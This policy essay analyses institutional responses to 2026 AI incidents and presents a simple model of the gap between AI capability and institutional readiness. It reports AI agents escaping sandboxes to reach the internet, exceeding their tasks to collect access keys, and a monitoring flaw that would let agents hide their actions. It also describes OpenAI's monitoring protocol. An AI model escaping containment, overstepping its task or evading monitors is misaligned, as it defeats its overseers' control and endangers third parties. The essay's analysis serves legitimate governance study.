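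### Two pauses at OpenAI

In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the most dangerous level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down because of Astra even if Hugging Face had never noticed the breach.

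OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly and extend its monitoring. Software now inspected a model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert was serious, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false; otherwise, they were expected to stop the activity. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered, which suggests that OpenAI's response went beyond public statements.

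The announced measures did not stop a research model from using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, less than five weeks after the announcement. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that, in the same month, agents collecting data from US government websites went beyond their tasks and found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

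OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape the secured environment, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That is far too short to build up much of a compute overhang. OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitoring, a modest standard given that agents had just escaped by routes nobody knew about.

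On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

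The pauses do well on cause and reasonably well on fit, but they have little force because OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. An outsider who thought 1 October was too early to restart could do nothing about it.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. This was ten days after OpenAI had identified its own agents in the Hugging Face case, which may have prompted Anthropic to look. If so, Anthropic learned from another company's accident within weeks, much faster than governments usually learn from each other's disasters. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

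In September Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. This could help, since METR and Redwood found things in their review that OpenAI had missed. But evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism. A firm commitment would specify who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whether they can delay a training run. Without the power to delay training, they might report problems only after the model is in use.

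### A promise at the White House

On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and that same day the president ordered officials to use it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent board members to make sure problems get fixed.

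The incidents very likely contributed to the accord. Its controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, as happened in the July breach. It also followed a summer of alarming disclosures and came from a president who had repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation.

The accord's main weakness is that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. More than two months later, the companies were still setting voluntary deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with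 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to hold the first meetings of their board committees by 31 January. None of these steps was due by 4 December, and the audits themselves would come only after the auditors were hired.

An auditor can also be too lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the problem a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, though her question is still a good one. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but Congress created a public board to inspect those auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The accord has no similar body to inspect AI auditors.

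Existing laws may give a voluntary promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and has long done so against firms that break their own privacy policies. If a company falsely announces that outsiders check its safeguards, the FTC could in principle treat the announcement as deceptive. But it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise, and a one-page accord can easily be vague.

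The FTC was already investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The breach therefore can't have started the inquiry, although it may have widened it or given the agency better questions to ask. Baker Botts presents the inquiry as part of the pressure that grew after the summer's breaches, and expects the agency to demand documents and executives' testimony.

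The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also vice chair of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how liability law applies to AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report within 120 days. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

### Laws that were already on their way

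Unlike the accord, state laws can be enforced in court. But Illinois passed its law on AI audits before the July breach. That law is evidence that legislators can act without a disaster, and it counts against the claim that reform happens only after a gap becomes painful.

California's audit laws are harder to classify. Legislators must normally introduce a bill by late February, so a law signed in the autumn was usually under way well before July. But they can also replace most of a bill's text near the end of the session. To show that the breach made a difference, one would have to compare the bill's wording and likely votes before July with the final wording and votes. A sponsor's speech about Hugging Face would be weaker evidence, since politicians often cite a recent scandal to promote a bill they already wanted.

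METR and Redwood's findings suggest that audits would address part of what went wrong, but the timing of audits matters. OpenAI went through a breach, two pauses and two restarts in under three months, and an auditor who came once a year could have missed all of it.

The EU moved in the opposite direction. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, and the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law came into force that postponed them to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. The amending law took effect two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but like the Illinois law it was not a response to the attack, because the European Commission had proposed the delay in 2025. The duties would not have stopped a research agent in an OpenAI test. Still, the breach did not persuade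 European governments to reconsider the delay, which is evidence against the expectation that a visible danger will produce stricter rules.

Anthropic had also loosened its own rules. In February it dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That summer it paused some of its training, though no pledge required it to. A company can therefore still restrain itself after dropping a pledge, but customers and governments have less to hold it to.

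### The overnight order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful official action of the year was the US order in June, before the July breach, that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema notes that it covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic presumably shut out every customer because it had no quick way to check their nationalities.

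In the spring, an earlier version of Mythos had proved able to carry out cyberattacks, and a government might reasonably want to keep such a model away from foreign intelligence services while it worked out what else to do. But nationality is a poor guide to risk. An American criminal can also misuse a model, and when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the danger came from the developer's own test.

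The government acted quickly enough, but it had no way to act precisely. If it had already agreed with the companies on how to verify users and which functions to restrict, it could have limited the dangerous uses of the models while letting hospitals or schools keep using them for other purposes. An institution without such tools has to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down, and it may do one and then the other.

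Trump took a quieter step that month that was closer to a reform, ordering a voluntary system under which officials could examine powerful models before their release. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes it as an attempt to give the government more visibility. Officials were reacting to what new models could do, so a visible capability can prompt action without an accident. The system evidently did not prevent the July breach, which involved at least one model that OpenAI was still developing, and examining a model before release comes too late if it causes trouble during testing.

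### Repairs that broke other things

In November a series of technology failures disrupted American banks, airlines and federal agencies. More than 18,000 flights were affected, and hundreds of millions of people had trouble with Microsoft's services. Cybersecurity experts thought companies had probably caused the failures by rushing to patch software flaws that AI had uncovered. The top US intelligence official called them separate outages connected with maintenance and technical changes. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports both accounts, which are compatible because patching is a kind of maintenance and the official was mainly denying a coordinated attack.

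If the experts are right, trying to adapt hurt the companies. AI found flaws faster than engineers could test the fixes, much as it produced code faster than people could review it at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A business in this position must either install a patch quickly and risk breaking its own systems, or test it for a month while attackers, who may have the same AI, look for the flaw. More pressure helps only if the business also gets more engineers or a safer way to install patches.

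The White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A person familiar with the decision said he lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been a senior cybersecurity executive, so the change may do some good. But replacing the director doesn't itself fix the flaws that AI has found, and removing an official is one of the easiest ways to look responsive after a failure.

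### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An agent that escapes onto the internet can reach computers in another country within seconds, so a national response may not be enough. The United States and China discussed this in 2026, but they had agreed to do so before the breach. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Officials had held the first round by 24 September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on it.

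The breach may have influenced what the two presidents discussed. Later that week, they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In May he had stressed the need to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a concern about criminals and terrorists. By September the possible topics also included agents that acted without any criminal's help.

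The United States and China planned another round of talks by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions no separate session of officials. Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but nobody explained what these were or when negotiators would draft them.

Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they did not include this in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. This position extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rivalry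 continued alongside the talks, and three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The incident channel could become the most useful of these agreements. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without a company's report, American officials may not know about a breach in time to warn Beijing. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The voluntary accord is a weak basis for the channel, which would also do nothing for Australia.

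### Good policy or backlash

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that political pressure will produce good policy fast enough on its own. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that AI was improving exponentially while political institutions moved at their usual pace. In September, after a summer of breaches, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies bring in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally.

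The argument for coordination is strong. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, which is presumably why Anthropic had made its willingness to pause depend on having a lead. If all the leading companies slow down together, none loses its position. But Anthropic would help write the terms, and established firms can often survive rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. Ferguson has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for such a "moat". An independent body that set the pace would answer much of this objection, provided the companies did not choose its members.

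Glen Weyl, James Evans and Chris White argue in their Noema essay on AI and institutions that Amodei's agenda lists areas of society that need "reimagining" but doesn't examine what the work would involve. They want large, coordinated investment in institutions, including ways to prove who is human online and to trace where a video came from. They worry about "execution without verification", in which AI makes decisions and content easy to produce while people's capacity to check them stays limited. OpenAI's second escape and the November outages both look like examples.

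The historical cases suggest that crises can lead to good institutions, though often slowly. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to create the research agency that later built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but the network did not start running until 1969. The Bretton Woods conference, which founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, met fifteen years after the crash of 1929, during the Second World War.

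Taiwan moved faster. In 2014 protesters occupied its parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with China. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v helped calm the dispute, and their methods fed into vTaiwan, a public consultation system that finds statements opposing groups agree on. The programmers had been working together since 2012, so they did not have to create an organisation during the crisis. The government was also willing to use what they offered.

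The essay selected successful cases, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to reform. Weyl and his colleagues do warn that India's digital identity system, which brought hundreds of millions of people into banking, also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest when its fingerprint and other biometric checks failed. An institution built quickly can still work badly. As after the Black Death, the result depends a good deal on who has power when the building starts.

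Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, is more worried about backlash. Writing before the incidents of 2026, he compares AI with nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He argues that rapid AI progress creates "latent political energy" that almost anyone can direct at almost anything. People who fear for their jobs may attach their anger to whichever party or scapegoat is available. He notes that American dockworkers defeated port automation, and he expects office workers, who are richer and more numerous, to fight harder. He advises people who want AI to succeed to prevent disasters and to offer those who lose out something better than vague gains for the economy.

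The American midterm elections in November gave his argument some support. Voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump continued to support new data centres but told communities to "make them pay", roughly the bargain Leicht recommends. But many things besides AI affect elections, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Ansari's pause might also be good policy, in which case "backlash" would be the wrong word for it.

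The nuclear comparison also overstates the effect of Three Mile Island. Orders for American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. The accident deepened the decline, but it also led to a reform that Leicht leaves out. Within nine months, the companies that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It began as self-policing, like the White House accord, but gained real force, partly because the industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover. The companies also knew that an accident at any plant could ruin them all, which is the source of the title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

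## When a gap speeds up reform and when it damages it: a simple model

A gap between capability and institutions can speed up repairs, as it did in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, or spoil them, as may have happened with the rushed software patches of November 2026. A small model shows how much the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The model is an original illustration, not a forecast, and its numbers for institutions are assumptions.

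### A gap that never closes

Let *C* be AI capability and *I* be institutional readiness, and pretend for now that one unit can measure both. If *I* equals *C*, institutions can use and govern everything AI can do. The civilizational overhang is *C* − *I*. Capability grows at a constant rate *g*, and readiness follows it:

*dC*/*dt* = *gC*

*dI*/*dt* = *k*(*C* − *I*)

The expressions on the left give the rates per year at which capability and readiness are rising at a given moment. The speed of repair, *k*, is the fraction of the remaining gap that institutions are closing per year. If *k* is 1/3 and AI stops improving, institutions close half the gap in about two years and 90% of it in about seven.

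Nelson and Phelps (1966) used the equation for readiness in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* to describe how the technology in use catches up with the best available. They noted that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt innovations earlier, and in their version of the equation, education raises *k*.

The ratio *r* = *I*/*C* is the share of AI's capability that institutions can handle. Repair raises it by *k*(*C* − *I*)/*C*, which is *k*(1 − *r*). Growth in capability lowers it by *gr*, because the same readiness is now a smaller share of a larger total. Together,

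*dr*/*dt* = *k*(1 − *r*) − *gr*

When *r* is low, repair outweighs growth and *r* rises. When *r* is high, it falls. The two effects cancel at the steady state,

*r* = *k*/(*k* + *g*)

Nelson and Phelps reached the same result with different letters. The gap disappears in the long run only if the frontier stops moving.

If capability doubles every seven months, *g* is ln 2 ÷ (7/12), or about 1.19 a year. With *k* = 1/3, *r* settles near 0.22, so institutions can handle a bit over a fifth of what AI can do. If capability doubles every four months, *g* is about 2.08 and *r* settles near 0.14. (Seven months is slightly slower than METR's long-run trend for AI time horizons, and four months is between that trend and METR's faster trend since 2024.) Once *r* settles, the overhang is a fixed share of capability, so it keeps doubling every seven or four months too.

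The steady state depends only on the ratio of *k* to *g*, so either doubling the speed of repair or halving the growth rate of AI raises *r* from 0.22 to 0.36. In the model, there is no reason to prefer one change to the other, except that one may be cheaper or easier to bring about.

The value *k* = 1/3 is a guess, but legislation offers a rough check. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, counts 1.67 years from the launch of ChatGPT to the EU AI Act's entry into force, and two more until most of the Act was due to apply. At *k* = 1/3, institutions would close about 70% of a fixed gap in those 3.67 years. That seems too fast for legislation, because the EU then postponed the Act's high-risk duties and the Act covers only some of what ChatGPT can do. The same rate is far too slow for the organisations that checked the Riemann proof.

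Kim's own model gives a more hopeful result because it assumes that technology and institutions both follow S-shaped curves that end at 1, so institutions always catch up. He finds that starting legislation a year earlier cuts the accumulated gap by 64%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one cuts it by 30%. Much of that difference comes from the assumption that an earlier start brings forward the midpoint of institutional coverage by a full year, while a shorter rollout brings it forward by only six months. Kim warns that he has not calibrated the model on historical data.

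### What a one-year halt gains

Suppose capability stops growing for a year (*g* = 0) while institutions continue to adapt. This multiplies the unready share, 1 − *r*, by *e*<sup>−1/3</sup>, or about 0.72. The unready share falls from 0.78 to 0.56, so *r* rises from 0.22 to about 0.44.

The gain fades once growth resumes. At the seven-month rate, half of it is gone in five and a half months. It could also vanish at once if computing power built up during the halt. A single doubling of capability on the first day afterwards would be enough to return *r* to 0.22. Institutions would still have been better prepared for a year, which matters if that year was dangerous.

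### When the gap changes the speed of repair

So far *k* has stayed the same however far institutions fall behind, but productive misalignment requires it to change with the gap. Let *x* = 1 − *r* be the relative gap, the share of AI's capability that institutions can't handle.

If the gap mobilises reform, people repair faster when *x* is larger. A simple rule is *k* = 1/3 + *x*. Putting this into the steady state gives

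(1/3 + 1 − *r*)(1 − *r*) = *gr*

which at the seven-month rate has the solution *r* ≈ 0.43. The speed of repair is then about 0.90, nearly three times the baseline.

If the gap weakens institutions, staff spend their time on emergencies and have less left for improvements. Let *k* = (1/3)(1 − *x*/2), so that repair slows to half speed as *x* approaches 1. Readiness then settles near 0.14.

| Effect of the gap on repair | Speed of repair, *k* | *r*, seven-month doubling | *r*, four-month doubling |
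|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Mobilises reform | 1/3 + *x* | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Wears institutions down | (1/3)(1 − *x*/2) | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Readiness is about three times as high in the mobilising case as in the wearing-down case, even though AI improves at the same speed in both. In this model, the dispute over productive misalignment is about whether *k* rises or falls as *x* grows. The sizes of both effects are invented, so the table can't show how much either one matters in practice.

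But even the mobilising case does not justify widening the gap. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, *k* rises by about 12%, from 0.90 to 1.01, while *g* rises by 75%, so readiness drops from 0.43 to 0.33. Similarly, if a heater burns harder only as the room gets colder, opening a window makes it burn harder but still leaves the room colder.

This does not depend on the particular rule. At the steady state, *k* must equal *gr*/(1 − *r*), so if *g* rises and *r* does not fall, *k* must rise. But if *r* does not fall, the gap does not widen, and nothing makes people repair faster. Readiness therefore has to fall whenever a wider gap is the only source of the extra effort.

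A better argument for the deliberate claim is that a shock might raise *k* permanently. South Korea kept its emergency testing law after MERS ended. If one bad year left *k* at 1/2 instead of 1/3, *r* would eventually settle near 0.30 instead of 0.22, without the gap having to stay wide. That could be very valuable if the improvement lasted and justified the harm done during the bad year.

### Evidence on the sign

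Research on natural disasters gives little support to the mobilising case. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries using their own scores for progress on 22 measures to reduce disaster risk. About three-quarters reported improvement between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period did not generally improve more, and the relationship was weak and slightly negative.

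Governments assessed their own work, and a flood is an imperfect measure of *x* because it may only reveal a gap that already existed. Still, on this evidence, the baseline, in which the gap has no effect on *k*, is a better first guess than *k* = 1/3 + *x*.

Case studies of crises look more encouraging. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 86 studies, 85% of which reported a change in what governments did. When a crisis changed the pace of policymaking, it most often sped it up. But the reviewers searched for articles on crises and policymaking or policy change, so their sample can't show how often a crisis leads to no reform. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform?*, conclude from earlier research that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. They think much depends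 on whose explanation of the crisis people accept. People will want repairs if they come to see a disaster as bad luck, but are more likely to want reform if they see it as a symptom of a deeper fault.

Administrative overload is the main evidence for the wearing-down case. *Conclusion* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025), the last chapter of a book on overloaded agencies, reports that the stock of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662% between 1976 and 2020, while administrative resources stagnated at best. Agencies coped by delaying some tasks and abandoning others, though some agencies did much better than others. *Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025) looks for causal evidence of this mechanism in the American Acid Rain Program, and notes that a new policy without new staff can make an administration less effective overall. A new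 law that seems to prove a gap has mobilised people may therefore still slow down later repairs.

The wearing-down effect can also be much worse than in the table. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a study of how poor countries catch up with rich ones, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared Nelson and Phelps's equation with a version in which distance from the leader slows learning. In the notation used here, their version makes *k* proportional to *r*. If *k* = *r*/3, which is the same as (1/3)(1 − *x*), readiness falls towards zero instead of settling at 0.14, because repair can never keep up with growth of 1.19 a year.

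Their data, for 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, favoured this harsher version. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity, and 22 of them did fall further behind. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold, mostly because the spread of education had built up the other countries' own ability to learn.

Nobody knows whether institutions facing AI behave like economies facing foreign technology. It could also be true both that a gap speeds up reform and that it damages it. In Benhabib and Spiegel's version, catch-up is fastest at middle distances. A school that receives a few AI-written essays may quickly revise its rules, while one that receives thousands may not have time to. The effect on reform would then be positive for small gaps and negative for large ones, and evidence from a small gap would be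 a bad reason to open a large one.

### What the model leaves out

Capability and readiness have no common unit, so nobody can measure the current value of *r*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that equations like these follow from how someone chose to represent the problem and are not evidence that a gap is widening. It also notes that a better model does not automatically gain wider permissions or more influence. Some of the capability counted in *C* may therefore stay in a laboratory and put no strain on institutions.

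The model also simplifies by holding *g* constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses models in which AI improves itself and capability grows faster than exponentially. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also lets better AI speed up research, and its capability index takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and about three to cover the second. If *g* keeps rising like this, the steady state keeps falling, and *r* keeps falling with it instead of settling.

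Readiness can also decay, but the model assumes that what institutions have built stays useful. For example, some rules apply only to AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now improve results by using more computing power when a model runs, which may make such thresholds less effective. If a fifth of readiness became obsolete each year, the baseline would drop from 0.22 to about 0.19.

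The equations do not include harm. After a shock, *r* returns to the same steady state whether the shock cost a company a week's sales or killed a million people. Using the model to argue that a temporary gap is harmless would therefore be circular.

Institutions also differ too much for a single *k* to describe them all. At the seven-month rate, an agency with *k* = 2 settles at 0.63 and one with *k* = 0.1 settles at 0.08. Their average is about 0.35, which describes neither agency and does not help people who depend on the slower one.

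Finally, *I* can only go up or down, so it doesn't capture whether a reform is good or bad. One study in the review by Capano and colleagues contrasts Germany, which responded to the refugee crisis by building inclusive coalitions, with Hungary, whose government used the crisis to consolidate power. Both responses might count as higher readiness if we measured it by the number of new laws and officials.

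### How to estimate the speed of repair

The first requirement is a task for which capability and readiness can be measured in the same unit, such as security flaws per month. In an invented example, AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in a hospital group's software, and engineers can safely fix 20. Six months later, AI still finds 100 a month and the engineers can fix 32. The shortfall has fallen from 80 to 68, so *k* = ln(80/68) ÷ 0.5, or about 1/3 a year. The same calculation would work for journal submissions and competent reviews, or for incident reports and proper investigations.

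*Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses data from 21 countries between 1976 and 2018 to measure the gap between the ordinary policies agencies had to implement and their capacity to implement them. The gap was smaller where policymakers bore some responsibility for implementation and implementers had a say in writing policies. This suggests that governments can raise *k* without waiting for a shock.

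Estimating how *k* responds to the gap is harder, because slow repair itself widens the gap. A researcher who compared a hundred hospitals on a single day would find that wide gaps and slow repair go together, even if gaps had no effect on repair. A better study would follow the same hospitals before and after a new AI model suddenly raised the number of known flaws, by more in some hospitals than in others for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. If repair then sped up most where the gap had widened most, that would support the mobilising case. If repair slowed most in those hospitals, that would suggest that wider gaps make repair slower.

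The study would need to run for several years to distinguish a lasting rise in *k* from a burst of effort that fades. It should also count tested fixes and trained staff rather than announcements. The responses to the 2026 incidents can't yet supply such data because they are too recent and nobody measured most of the institutions beforehand.
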